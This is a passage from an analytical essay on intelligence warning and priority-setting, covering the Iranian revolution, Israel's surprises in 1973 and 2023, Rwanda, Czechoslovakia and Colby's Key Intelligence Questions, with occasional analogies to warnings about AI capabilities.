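The absence of an indicator can be informative too. If the analysts know that there has been no call-up, the 2% probability falls to just under 1%. If they have no report of one, but had little chance of getting one, it should stay at about 2%. Grabo warned against confusing these cases, and told analysts to avoid the phrase "we have no evidence that" when they were unlikely to find any.

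Analysts usually have to choose among more than two explanations. Ramsey and Boerner asked five people experienced in warning to score 28 of the 123 indicators against seven possibilities, from a surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Scores ran from −2, strong evidence against, to +2, strong evidence in favour. An indicator that fits two possibilities equally well doesn't help analysts choose between them. On the eight indicators that Ramsey and Boerner examined most closely, limited war and guerrilla war had very similar scores, while surprise attack had a different pattern. Some disagreements between the judges disappeared once they agreed what each possibility meant, which supports writing the question carefully first. However, the scores were opinions, not a count of what had happened before real wars.

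Nobody has a reliable table of such percentages for wars, because wars are too few and too different. Grabo reports two attempts to apply Bayes' theorem to past crises. For Korea, the evidence available in mid-November 1950 gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a major Chinese intervention. For Cuba, the odds were more than 3 to 1 against strategic missiles in mid-September 1962 and were even by the end of the first week of October, a week before the Americans found them. Both exercises took place after the event, and Grabo doubted that anyone could recreate the confusion of a live crisis. She noted that analysts who felt uncomfortable with the resulting odds could lower their assessments. She valued the method mainly because it made people examine each piece of evidence, and thought it hardly mattered whether the answer was 65% or 75%.

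The starting figure needs the same scrutiny. If the analysts had begun at 20% instead of 2%, the call-up alone would have raised their estimate to 60%. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged war unlikely because they assumed that Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran. They rarely examined that assumption, according to *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002).

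### The cost of false alarms

If the analysts in the example gave warning after every call-up, they would raise 980 false alarms to catch 120 attacks, or about eight for each attack caught. If only 0.2% of situations were dangerous, they would raise about 83 for each attack caught, even though the indicator would be as good as before. In the original example, waiting until the diplomats' families had also gone home would cut the false alarms from 980 to 98, but the analysts would miss 128 of the 200 attacks instead of 80. The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer choosing where to set an alert level.

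False alarms cost money and reduce trust. Davis (2003), who had worked for the CIA since 1956, observed that officials remember warnings that came to nothing and worry about paying for defences they may not need. Money and attention spent on one threat cannot be spent on another. Analysts risk being blamed for a surprise if they hold back, but they get a reputation for false alarms if they warn too often.

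The cost of the response determines whether eight false alarms are too many. If the probability is 11%, a precaution that would prevent all the damage is worth taking when the damage would be more than about nine times the cost. Putting a few units on alert could easily meet that test when a full mobilisation would not. Grabo likewise held that a warning's importance to an official depends on the possible consequences as well as the odds. A scale of probability words in her book labels 11% "improbable", and an official who read only that word might reject a cheap and sensible precaution.

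A correct warning can look like a false alarm. When a government acts on a warning and the enemy backs down, nothing happens, and the analysts can rarely prove that they averted a disaster, as Grabo pointed out in her earlier work. This makes it difficult to measure how often warnings are right.

Analysts' most recent failure also affects how readily they give warning. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, American officials worried for a long time that the Soviet Union would invade Romania next, although there was almost no evidence of troops gathering at the Romanian border. One senior intelligence official argued that they had been wrong not to assume the worst about Czechoslovakia and must now do so for Romania. Raising the starting probability somewhat was reasonable, but the lack of a build-up should have lowered it again.

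### Strategic and tactical warning

An early warning gives officials more options and lets them respond with fewer resources. Patton and Grabo distinguished two kinds of warning mainly by timing. A commander receives tactical warning, perhaps from radar, once attacking forces are already on the move. Strategic warning comes earlier, sometimes by months, while a government can still move its own forces or negotiate. Grabo admitted that the line was blurred, since many people would also call a warning tactical if analysts judged an attack imminent.

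Davis distinguished tactical from strategic warning by subject. Tactical warning concerns a specific incident, including who will strike, where, when and how. Strategic warning concerns a change in the general level or character of a danger, before there are signs of any particular incident, so that officials can decide how much to prepare. Much of what Grabo's lists were meant to detect would arguably be tactical by this definition, because analysts used them to look for preparations for a particular attack. For AI, "some model will probably be able to help a novice make a biological weapon within a year" would be a strategic warning, and "the model due out on Thursday can do so" would be a tactical one.

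Davis compared national defence to protecting a house. The owner cannot know which night a burglar will come, but can install outdoor lights, better locks and an alarm. These precautions make false alarms less of a problem, because a strategic warning does not have to get the date right and the locks remain useful even if no burglar comes that year. But the owner has to pay for them without knowing whether anyone will ever break in, and must also consider insurance against fire and flood. Davis therefore wanted analysts to choose topics by how much damage a threat could do rather than how likely it was. He would judge their work by the damage it helped to limit, not by how many predictions came true.

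Davis considered the attacks of 11 September 2001 a tactical surprise. But on his reading of the public record, intelligence agencies had said clearly and often in the preceding months that the likelihood of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was high and rising. Officials received and believed this strategic warning, but did not take protective measures to match. Davis wrote this for a CIA research centre, which had an interest in showing that the agency had done its part. Instead of simply calling for louder warnings, he proposed that policy officials help choose the topics and indicators from the start, so that they would recognise their own reasoning in a warning when it came.

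## When did stated priorities cause a surprise to be missed?

Davis thought officials had enough warning before 11 September 2001 and did too little with it. But the agencies had also paid little attention to Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda had its camps. The day before the attacks, Afghanistan was only a Tier 3 US intelligence priority, and the US military had not ordered a new map of the country for four years. In the doctoral thesis *Requirements, Priorities, and Mandates*, Abdalla (2017) blames this on a lack of regular reviews.

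President Bill Clinton formalised the tiers of intelligence priorities in 1995. Tier 0 was for short crises, Tier 1 for hostile states, Tier 1A for dangers that cross borders and Tier 4 for the countries that needed least coverage. Abdalla infers from Clinton's speeches that terrorism belonged in Tier 1A, so a terrorist group could rank near the top while the country that sheltered it ranked near the bottom. The matrix introduced in 2003 makes such a mismatch easier to spot.

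In 1996 the staff of the House intelligence committee found that coverage of low-ranked subjects had suffered badly and that long-running conflicts had filled Tier 0. Changes to the list needed approval from the president, who had stopped reviewing it, so old subjects stayed on the list while new ones remained near the bottom. By 2001 the National Security Agency had 1,500 formal requirements and 20,000 essential elements of information to cover.

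Priorities can narrow what an intelligence service sees in at least six ways:

- Officials give a low-ranked subject few collectors, and the shortage of reports then makes it look quiet.
- They ask questions that take a belief for granted, so that even a correct answer cannot correct it.
- They rely on a reassuring belief that only the disaster itself could disprove.
- They raise a subject's rank too late for collectors to find new sources.
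- Collectors drop a source because it has produced nothing useful for a long time.
- Old subjects fill the list and leave no room for new ones.

In most real surprises two or three of these occurred together, along with causes that had little to do with priorities.

### Iran's low rank

Iran's revolution is a well-documented example. The shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, was a close American ally. Protests against him spread from January 1978, and he left the country on 16 January 1979. By 11 February Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric the shah had exiled in the 1960s, was in power. The CIA's internal review, *Analysis of NFAC's Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, Mid-1977* (June 1979), examined how the agency's analysts had used their information up to early November 1978, when they accepted that the shah might fall. Its main author was Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied misperception,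 according to Byrne's *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* (2019).

The reviewers wrote that Iranian domestic politics had been a low priority for several years. Collectors reported the views of the elite, but analysts needed to know what other Iranians thought and how strongly they felt. Analysts had received little information about Khomeini since the mid-1960s. They did not know whether he had built a network of followers or how widely his recorded speeches circulated in Iran, and they had a transcript of only one. The senior political analyst had repeatedly asked for more collection on religion.

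According to Abdalla, the CIA normally had up to ten officers in Iran, but six or seven of them worked on the Soviet Union and China, and the rest followed matters such as oil and arms sales. In 1976 the State Department refused an interagency group's request for one more reporting officer in Tehran, and by 1978 its intelligence bureau had no full-time analyst for Iran. Abdalla also estimates that Iran received less than 1% of the intelligence budget, but this is only an informed guess because she applies a 1975 breakdown to a later year.

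The CIA's reviewers found it striking that nobody had written a paper focused on the main question, which was whether the shah's regime could be overthrown. They thought managers should have asked when the shah would crack down, what might split the opposition and how deeply people hated him. Instead, analysts wrote short items on the latest events for the *National Intelligence Daily*, a classified bulletin for officials.

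On 12 September 1978 the State Department's bureau called for a paper on the shah's short-term prospects. The CIA's analytical centre took a week to agree that someone should write it, and the State Department took another ten days to produce a draft. Protests had eased in the meantime, and the draft said that the shah no longer seemed to be in immediate danger. An earlier paper might have given warning, but the reviewers pointed out that officials could hardly have requested one much sooner, because they would first have had to recognise that he was in serious trouble.

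A higher priority ranking alone might not have helped. Byrne notes that the shah had insisted that American intelligence keep away from his opponents, and that Washington had complied. Abdalla quotes a CIA analyst who remarked in December 1978 that anyone who wanted information on the opposition should have turned Iran into an unfriendly country, because the agency would then have looked for sources there.

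Analysts also made little use of signs that anyone could see. Merchants repeatedly closed the bazaars in 1978. The *Daily* mentioned on 11 May that that year's closures were the first in over a decade, but never returned to the subject. The government tried and failed to stage rallies for the shah. Crowds kept coming back after soldiers fired on them, which showed how strongly people felt. Analysts could have read these signs without more spies, but only if someone had asked how strong the opposition was.

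Outside experts, who had no official list to follow, also missed much of this. In March 1978 the scholar James Bill forecast serious trouble for the shah without mentioning religion, and two books on Iran completed that year gave the religious opposition at most two pages each. Iran's low rank therefore explains much of the analysts' ignorance about the mosques, but less of their failure to see the danger to the regime.

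### A belief that only a revolution could disprove

The analysts expected the shah to survive because they believed that the opposition would split and that he would use force if things became serious. The CIA's reviewers noticed that almost nothing short of a collapse could count against either belief, since the opposition might still split later and the shah might still crush the next demonstration. His restraint even reassured people, because it seemed to show that the situation was not serious. But it was almost no evidence of whether he was saving his strength or had lost his nerve, because he would have held back in either case.

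The two beliefs also conflicted. Repression would probably unite the opposition, and the longer the shah waited for the opposition to split, the more force he would need. Yet nobody wrote a paper on whether he would crack down. Analysts who reported daily events rarely had to consider the question, because they could report a crackdown if one happened, and until then it remained possible.

The reviewers thought that logic and past history supported the belief that the shah would use force, and that most observers outside the government shared it. Balzer (2019), in *Policy, Perception, and Misperception*, reads the history differently. The shah fled abroad at a critical moment in the 1953 coup that saved his throne. When Khomeini's followers filled the streets ten years later, his prime minister ordered the troops to fire. The American embassy had reported as early as 1951 that indecision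 was a permanent part of his character. If Balzer is right, the regime had twice survived because someone else was firm, and analysts could have asked who would be firm in 1978.

The belief did have some basis. On 8 September 1978, soldiers fired on demonstrators in Tehran's Jaleh Square, killing about 200 people by the American ambassador's estimate, which Abdalla cites. The protests then grew, but twenty days after the shooting the Defense Intelligence Agency still expected the shah to remain in power for another ten years.

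To prevent such mistakes, the CIA's reviewers wanted analysts to make precise, explicit predictions. If analysts had written down in the spring what they expected by the autumn, they might have noticed that events were diverging from their beliefs. They could also have warned readers that any proof against the belief in a crackdown would probably come very late. The belief that an AI developer will stop "if a model becomes really dangerous" is similar, unless whoever holds it also says what the developer should have done by what date.

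Jervis was more pessimistic about how far careful reasoning helps. In his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, he argued that people who foresee a surprise often handle the evidence no better than those who miss it, but start with a belief that happens to fit. For example, the British official Robert Vansittart decided within months of Hitler taking office that Hitler was aggressive, and then interpreted each ambiguous report to fit that view, much as the appeasers did with theirs. On this account, a better list of questions would have helped with Iran only if somebody who doubted the shah had helped to write it.

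### Israel's wrong question in 1973

Before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence had a testable belief about when Egypt and Syria would attack, but the test was for the wrong kind of war. Its analysts held that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons, above all long-range aircraft, that could strike deep inside Israel and disable its airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. In 1974 the Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, criticised this "conception" as one of the main reasons for the surprise.

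The reasoning was sensible at first. Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967, and Egyptian leaders had good reason not to fight again until they could prevent another such attack. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight with the weapons he had. He planned to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land within range of his anti-aircraft missiles. This plan did not require bombers that could reach Israel's airfields.

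Israeli analysts could therefore ask whether Egypt had acquired the aircraft, correctly answer no, and still draw the wrong conclusion. They might have done better to ask how small a war Egypt could usefully fight with the weapons it already had. When analysts treat a step as necessary, watching for it is useful only as long as the enemy still needs to take it.

Egypt was at or near the top of Israel's concerns, so low priority cannot explain this surprise. Israeli intelligence saw forces massing on both fronts and learned shortly before the attack that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Egypt and Syria. Analysts explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one largely as defensive, because they interpreted the evidence according to a belief about what Egypt needed to go to war.

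Other causes mattered too. Egypt used repeated exercises to hide its preparations. Israel had taken costly precautions during an alarm in the spring of 1973, and the fact that no war followed probably made people slower to react in the autumn. Historians still argue about how much to blame individual intelligence chiefs. But the way analysts framed the question seems to explain more than any other cause, since it gave them a reason to discount one sign after another. After the war, Israel set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view.

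### Re-ranking in Bogotá, Iran and Rwanda

If an urgent danger appears in a low-ranked place, officials can temporarily raise that place's rank without lowering any other. Abdalla calls this a "mandate shift" and examines it in four steps, asking whether officials raised the priority in time, released money and staff, got the agencies to work together and authorised the necessary operations. She then judges how well the agencies and the policymakers did their own jobs. She complains that investigators usually blame either the spies or the politicians, and so overlook decisions that the two make jointly. Because the priority lists are mostly secret, she often has to infer a change of rank from meetings and new working groups.

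Her first case is Bogotá in 1948. On 9 April a gunman killed Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, leader of Colombia's Liberal party, while US Secretary of State George Marshall was in the city for a conference of American states. Days of rioting followed. The CIA, less than a year old, had reported on 23 March that "Communist inspired agitators" might try to harm or embarrass Marshall. Its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, considered taking the report to the second-in-command at the State Department, but a National Security Council directive required him to send such material to the local American representative. That official and the ambassador declined to pass it on.

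Nobody raised Colombia's priority before or during the riots, so Abdalla scores all four steps as failures. The case is a poor example of slow re-ranking, though, because the United States had no formal list of priorities until 1950. Marshall had also heard similar warnings through his own department and thought it "quite ridiculous" to let them intimidate him.

The warnings were also mainly about communists. A month later the CIA attributed the riots more to Latin America's political and economic tensions than to an international communist conspiracy. Concern about communism had narrowed what its officers looked for, which probably did more harm than Colombia's priority ranking. Even with perfect priorities, the CIA probably would not have predicted the murder.

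Iran fits the model better. In August 1978 the director of central intelligence, Stansfield Turner, introduced a list of 59 National Intelligence Topics. Abdalla infers from later documents that Iran was graded C, the lowest of three grades. The Jaleh Square shooting came during the Camp David peace talks between Egypt and Israel and did not change Iran's grade. Senior officials held their first urgent review of Iran policy on 2 November, after the ambassador cabled about a possible military takeover. Four days later another committee asked for intelligence on the army's loyalty and the opposition's plans.

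That left about ten weeks before the shah's departure. The government quickly created working groups and sent officials to Iran, and intelligence officers were finally free to talk to the shah's opponents. Abdalla counts the release of resources and the new authorisations as successes. She counts cooperation as a failure, because leaks and rivalries kept officials from sharing what they knew until late December, and the re-ranking as another, because it came too late. The re-ranking was also temporary, and Iran did not receive an A until August 1979, six months after the revolution.

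Abdalla argues that an earlier change was possible. She says that France had concluded by May 1978 that the shah would be gone within a year, and that Israel had a plan to evacuate its citizens by mid-August. But elsewhere in the thesis she includes France among the governments that misjudged his chances, which weakens the comparison. Two more months of contact with the opposition would still plausibly have helped. By mid-September the protests were so large that officials did not need secret information to justify the change.

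The same government moved quickly in Rwanda in 1994. On the evening of 6 April, somebody shot down the plane carrying the presidents of Rwanda and Burundi, and Hutu extremists began murdering Tutsis and moderate Hutus. Rwanda had been in one of the two lowest tiers, and the CIA had nobody at the American embassy. Within a day, the State Department had a task force working round the clock to get Americans out. The last official convoy crossed into Burundi on 10 April. Abdalla marks every step of the evacuation as a success.

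Officials never made a similar effort over the genocide, in which Abdalla says nearly a million people died in a hundred days. Once the Americans were safe, Rwanda no longer ranked as a high priority, and senior officials stayed away from the daily meetings. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that as far as he was concerned, "that ought to be the end of it".

For the first week, the low priority may have partly hidden the genocide from Washington, since analysts described the killing as a renewed civil war. But the *National Intelligence Daily* used the word "genocide" on 23 April, and three days later it reported eyewitness accounts that supported an estimate of 500,000 dead. Officials had the information and did not want to intervene. Eighteen American soldiers had died in a battle in Somalia the previous October, and the administration was already writing strict conditions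 for joining peacekeeping missions.

The contrast also shows that a question can be answered quickly when a decision depends on it. Officials needed an answer to "Where are the Americans, and how can they leave?" by a deadline so that they could act on it, and they had much of what they needed in about two days. No senior official was waiting to decide anything based on whether the killing was genocide. Priorities therefore explain some of the slow recognition in Rwanda but very little of the failure to act.

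### Was Iran a failure of policy?

Balzer argues that the usual story of an intelligence failure in Iran is a half-truth. By September 1978 more accurate and more alarming reports were reaching Washington, yet President Jimmy Carter's administration never reconsidered its support for the shah. Iran was the northern barrier against a Soviet push towards the Persian Gulf. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, would not consider that the shah might have to share power with parliament. Balzer accepts that intelligence had failed before that autumn, but he thinks policy mattered more.

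Byrne reaches a mixed verdict. The embassy in Tehran sent some detailed and perceptive reports on the religious opposition, including one that called Khomeini the movement's symbolic leader. But it often sent them in forms that senior officials did not normally see, or those officials ignored them. The officials were also busy with arms control and the Middle East peace talks. According to Abdalla, the House intelligence committee's staff was more critical of policymakers, finding that they had not asked for analysis of the shah's stability even while negotiating to sell him weapons.

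The CIA's reviewers thought of two ways to check whether the policy had also distorted the intelligence, and neither suggested that it had. If policy had bent the analysis, the State Department's bureau should have been more optimistic than the CIA, because it was closer to policymakers, but it had more doubts. Journalists, who had no stake in the shah's survival, should have been much gloomier than the government, but they were not much gloomier.

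The reviewers did not rule out a subtler influence. People who thought the shah was good for Iran also tended to think that he was secure and that America should support him, and each belief strengthened the others. Most people who predicted his fall disliked him, so analysts could dismiss their warnings as wishful thinking.

The policy explanation and the priorities explanation overlap, because policymakers help to set the priorities. The same confidence in the shah led Washington to support him, to accept limits on contact with his opponents and to leave Iran's internal affairs near the bottom of the list of intelligence priorities. That low ranking probably explains much of what American analysts did not know until about September 1978. After that, Balzer's explanation is stronger. It is uncertain, as Balzer says, whether a different policy would have preserved anything of value to the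 United States, and the outcome depended mainly on Iranians.

### What Israel stopped listening to before 7 October 2023

Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Later that month the New York Times reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' hand-held radios about a year earlier because it thought this was a waste of effort. The newspaper also reported that American agencies had largely stopped collecting intelligence on Hamas because they believed Israel had the group under control.

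Such a decision can look sensible at the time. Translators are scarce, and a manager who must cut something will probably start with a source that has yielded nothing for months. But a dull source can be useful for warning, because someone who has listened to its routine chatter for a year may notice when it changes. Once the listening stops, nobody can recover that sense of what is normal on the night before an attack.

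The Israeli military's own inquiry, published in February 2025, supports part of this explanation. It found that Israel had treated Gaza as a secondary threat behind Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and that officers had believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. It is much harder to say what the radios would have revealed, since Hamas kept its final preparations secret from most of its own fighters.

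Israel also had better information than radio conversations were likely to provide. According to a second New York Times report, from November 2023, Israel had obtained a Hamas battle plan more than a year before the attack and code-named it "Jericho Wall". Many officers thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

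The decision to stop listening therefore seems to explain a modest part of the surprise, and disbelief a larger part. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, admitted failures in handling the plan when it published its own findings in March 2025, but it also pointed to government policy, including a preference for keeping Gaza quiet and the flow of money from Qatar to Hamas. Thinly manned border defences then made the surprise far more damaging.

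### Czechoslovakia, where nobody lacked information

If bad priorities were the main cause of surprise, intelligence services should do well on their top priorities. The Soviet army was a top priority for America in 1968, and analysts had been refining their indicators of a Soviet attack for almost twenty years. That year, Czechoslovakia's communist leaders began to relax censorship and allow more political freedom. Soviet leaders objected and moved troops to the border.

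In July 1968 the Soviet Union announced a large supply exercise in its western regions, for which it called up reservists and took trucks from civilian use. A list of war indicators was meant to catch such preparations, and Moscow had announced some of them. Yet the invasion of Czechoslovakia on the night of 20–21 August surprised most senior officials in Washington.

Analysts struggled to decide what the build-up was for. The army at the border could have been there to invade or to frighten the Czechoslovak leaders into giving way. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders met at the end of July and seemed to reach a settlement a few days later. Many analysts also expected Moscow to hold back because an invasion would damage its relations with the West. The mobilisation was strong evidence that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to invade, but weaker evidence that it had decided to.

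More collection might have helped slightly. Satellites of the time sent their film back in capsules, so photographs could arrive too late to show a sudden move. But a higher priority would have made little difference, because analysts already had plenty of evidence of military preparations and disagreed about what it meant. Grabo's list of recurring errors in warning supports this. It begins with a failure to perceive unlikely but dangerous threats, which leads to inadequate collection. The other errors are poor communication between collectors, analysts and agencies, neglect of minority views, and vulnerability to deception, all of which can occur on a top-priority subject.

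Some people would not call 1968 a warning failure. Officials knew for months that the Soviet Union might invade, so they arguably had strategic warning in Davis's sense and lacked only tactical warning. An exact date would have helped diplomats and allied commanders prepare, but no large American decision depended on it because the United States was not going to fight for Czechoslovakia. Nobody therefore had a pressing reason to make the analysts settle their disagreement, even though Czechoslovakia was at the top of the priority list.

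## Is there evidence that stating questions first improves warning?

The invasion of Czechoslovakia surprised Washington even though the Soviet army was at the top of its list of intelligence priorities, and the revolution in Iran surprised it partly because Iran was near the bottom. Such cases cannot show how often a well-written question would have helped. That would require comparing agencies that wrote down their questions first with similar agencies that did not, and nobody appears to have done this. The closest thing to a trial came in the 1970s, when William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, gave the American intelligence agencies a short list of questions and tried to measure how well they answered them.

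### Colby's Key Intelligence Questions

When Colby took office in September 1973, he ran the CIA and was also supposed to coordinate the other agencies. They already had a priority list, a matrix that ranked nearly 10,000 combinations of 120 countries and 83 topics from 1 to 7. Abdalla recounts that a 1966 review had called the requirements of the time "a lamentably defective document" and far too long to be useful. Colby wanted a few general questions about the most important problems. In a memorandum, *Key Intelligence Questions for FY 1974*, he repeated what he had told the president, that the questions would be the main short-term guide to collection and analysis and that the agencies' success in answering them would influence their future resources.

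The Director of Central Intelligence's *Key Intelligence Questions Evaluation Process (KEP)* (1974) described how he would measure that success. A senior specialist, the National Intelligence Officer, took charge of each question. At the start of the period, the officer wrote down what the agencies knew, what they wanted to know and how they expected to find it out. At the end, the officer recorded what they had learned, what they still did not know and whether the users were satisfied. Answered questions would leave the list, and partly answered ones could return in a new form. The first round covered twelve questions and ran from 1 March to 1 September 1974. Colby called it a "shakedown cruise" in another memorandum, *Key Intelligence Questions for FY 1974*.

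This was a sensible way to find out whether agencies had learned what they were asked to learn, but it had two weaknesses as a test of warning. Colby had no comparison group of similar subjects without key questions, and he planned to measure what information agencies gained rather than whether they recognised dangers in time.

### How the agencies responded

Of the 69 questions for fiscal year 1975, about a third concerned Soviet foreign policy and military technology. Others dealt with subjects such as terrorism and the negotiating positions of Israel and the Arab states. The agencies were to agree on a plan for answering each question. In 1976, a U.S. Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies, chaired by Frank Church, found that the plans had appeared nine months after the questions and mostly listed work already under way. The committee could identify few activities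 that had changed because of the questions after a year.

The Defense Intelligence Agency managed the military attachés, officers at American embassies who report on foreign armed forces. Only 7% of the attachés' reports responded to Colby's questions, and those reports covered 34 of his 69 questions. The Defense Department had written more than a thousand key questions of its own, and the attachés responded mainly to those. The agency's staff wrote their usual collection requests and matched them to Colby's list afterwards.

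The CIA's clandestine service reported to Colby, but it also declined to redirect its work unless a question suited its existing objectives. Its managers had a practical reason, since recruiting a spy takes so long that they could answer an urgent question only if they already had a source in place.

The National Security Agency was the only large collector that made a serious effort to address the questions. About 70% of its requirements and half of its operating budget related to them. This may be partly because interceptors can probably change targets faster than spies can. But the 70% figure is hard to interpret, because the U.S. Senate committee also noted that few topics fell outside all 69 questions. An agency could therefore relate much of its work to the list without changing any of it.

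Colby's evaluation could not establish how much had changed, because the National Intelligence Officers had no staff to check what collectors told them and each officer judged success in his own way. The cost figures were no more reliable. To estimate what the attachés had spent on the questions, the Defense Intelligence Agency assumed that 60% of their budget paid for collection, multiplied that by the share of reports that responded to a question, and arrived at $1.3 million. The clandestine service estimated hours worked instead. The State Department gave no collection costs because it did not regard its diplomats' reports as intelligence.

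### Why the scheme ended

Colby had hoped that a committee of senior officials would discuss the first questions, but the chairman was too busy to hold the meeting, and Colby had to ask for written comments instead. As a result, the people whose needs the list was meant to express had done little to shape it. The intelligence agencies also objected, according to Douglas Garthoff, who wrote the CIA's history of its directors as leaders of those agencies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed out that the questions covered only a small part of defence intelligence and could distort the rest. The Navy "fervently hoped" that Colby would not make such radical changes halfway through another year.

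From December 1974 Colby was also occupied with press revelations about illegal CIA activities and the investigations that followed. President Ford dismissed him in November 1975. The successors to Colby's staff issued the last formal evaluation in the autumn of 1976. The foreword to the last set of questions included an admission that staff officers had been the main users of the earlier questions. Garthoff concludes that the scheme became a "staffing exercise without impact".

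The U.S. Senate committee thought the main problem was Colby's lack of authority. The Defense Department received about 80% of the national intelligence budget, so Colby could embarrass an agency that ignored a question but could not redirect its money. If the committee was right, the scheme hardly tested whether good questions improve warning, because most collectors never acted on them. Sending powerful organisations a list of questions mostly failed to change what they collected. A government that sends questions to AI developers it cannot compel would be in a similar position.

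More authority would not have solved everything, since it would not have given senior officials more time. Stansfield Turner, who became director in 1977, did persuade them to help write his National Intelligence Topics. He admitted that the first update, in December 1978, "was, frankly, not very successful". By the 1979 update, officials had added thirty topics and removed three, lengthening the list by 45%, which suggests that users add questions more readily than they remove them. Turner also found it hard to keep policymakers involved, and the topics lapsed when he left in 1981.

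### Does anyone follow the intelligence cycle?

Arthur Hulnick, who worked at the CIA for 28 years, thought such troubles were normal. In a 2006 article, *What's Wrong with the Intelligence Cycle*, he argued that policymakers seldom give intelligence services much guidance and assume the services know what they need. Intelligence managers therefore look for gaps in their knowledge and try to fill them. Collectors and analysts also often work in parallel, and analysts start writing before they have a complete set of new reports.

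Wheaton's blog, Sources and Methods (2011), quotes several authorities, including Hulnick, who doubt the intelligence cycle. Users' feedback on reports seems to be as unreliable as their first instructions. Sources and Methods notes that American national security staff commonly consider feedback "ad hoc at best".

The complaint is almost as old as the CIA. The CIA's *Synthesizing with Clients* quotes a 1948 letter to the agency's director from Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis. Kent warned that the agency's office for reports and estimates would probably lack friendly, confidential guidance because no policymaker or commander in its own organisation depended on it. He wanted its staff to have much closer contact with users such as the National Security Council.

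If users do not say what they need, somebody else decides for them. Abdalla reports the Church Committee's view that collectors really drove the requirements, using the national list to justify what they already wanted to do. Colby's attachés fit this account. They had access to foreign officers and routinely reported on them, then looked for a question their reports could answer.

This evidence is good because it comes from several independent insiders and from a committee with access to the files. But it shows only that officials rarely state their questions first, not whether doing so would improve warning.

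Some of the critics' reasons count against the practice itself, though. If users are too busy to write questions, or know too little about a subject to write good ones, the collectors' habits may serve them better than their own instructions. American officials in early 1978, for example, would probably not have asked how many followers Khomeini had. Sources and Methods therefore allows an intelligence officer to offer information the user did not request but would want to know, provided both understand what their organisation is trying to achieve.

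### Do agencies warn when told to look?

Abdalla replies most directly to the critics, arguing that American agencies do provide timely and useful warning when officials direct them to. She and her supervisor extend the argument beyond the United States in a journal article in *Intelligence, Policy, and the Mandate* (Abdalla and Davies, 2021). They write that a wrong ranking can hold up money, cooperation and permission for risky operations, and that investigators may then see only the resulting poor collection or analysis.

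Cuba shows how this can work. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, US officials became reluctant to fly U-2s over Cuba. They approved the flights again as the danger grew in 1962, and during the crisis that October they also approved low-level flights, which were much riskier. The pilots and cameras had been available all along, but officials accepted the risk of using them because the question had become more important.

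Abdalla and Davies also cite Richard Betts, an American scholar of intelligence failure, who suggested that a priority list almost predicts where a service will fail, because failures are most likely on the lowest-ranked subjects. Official reviews of surprises, including Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, have repeatedly found that the subject had ranked low.

That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because most subjects on any list have to rank low. If officials gave a high rank to a tenth of the combinations in Colby's matrix, and surprises were equally likely in all of them, nine surprises in ten would come from low-ranked combinations even if the ranking had no effect on what anyone saw. Officials presumably give higher ranks to more dangerous places, so a large share of surprises from low-ranked subjects would be somewhat stronger evidence than this example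 suggests, but nobody seems to have counted that share.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Officials tend to raise a subject's priority once there are visible signs of trouble, and visible trouble is easier to report on. Agencies could then appear to do well because they were told to look, when the visible trouble led to both the order and the good reports. The evacuation of Americans from Rwanda has this problem, since the fighting was already under way when officials asked where the Americans were. Better evidence would come from subjects that officials had made a priority before anything seemed wrong, perhaps because a new minister took an interest, but Abdalla's three cases contain no clear example. Israel in 1973 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 also show that a top priority does not guarantee a warning. She is probably right that neglect from above makes failure more likely, but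 three cases are too few to show that agencies generally succeed when told to look.

### Experiments on related methods

Psychologists have run controlled experiments on methods that resemble stating questions first. The best known of these methods is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst writes down all the plausible explanations before judging any of them, then lists the evidence and marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop people from choosing a favourite early and noticing only what supports it, which is roughly what Israeli analysts did in 1973.

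Tests of the method have been disappointing. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) gave 24 people a complex case to analyse. The method reduced bias towards a favourite explanation, but only among participants with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or to work as they liked. The analysts who used it often skipped steps. The evidence on bias was mixed, and the method may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

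Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami (2018) also tested fifty analysts, probably the same fifty, on a problem with a mathematically correct answer. The analysts judged which of four tribes a person belonged to, given statistics about each tribe. Those trained in the method were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate overall than the untrained group. A statistical correction helped far more: when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then combined the analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61%. In a larger experiment, with 227 participants and less reliable evidence, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) again found no advantage for the method.

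These experiments are the most rigorous evidence available, but the researchers supplied both the question and the evidence, and tested how well people combined the evidence. An intelligence requirement is supposed to help earlier, by influencing which evidence people gather. The experiments do give a reason to doubt that a procedure helps just because it is orderly and analysts like it. They also show that people leave out steps of a procedure soon after learning it, and people would probably do the same with a long requirements form.

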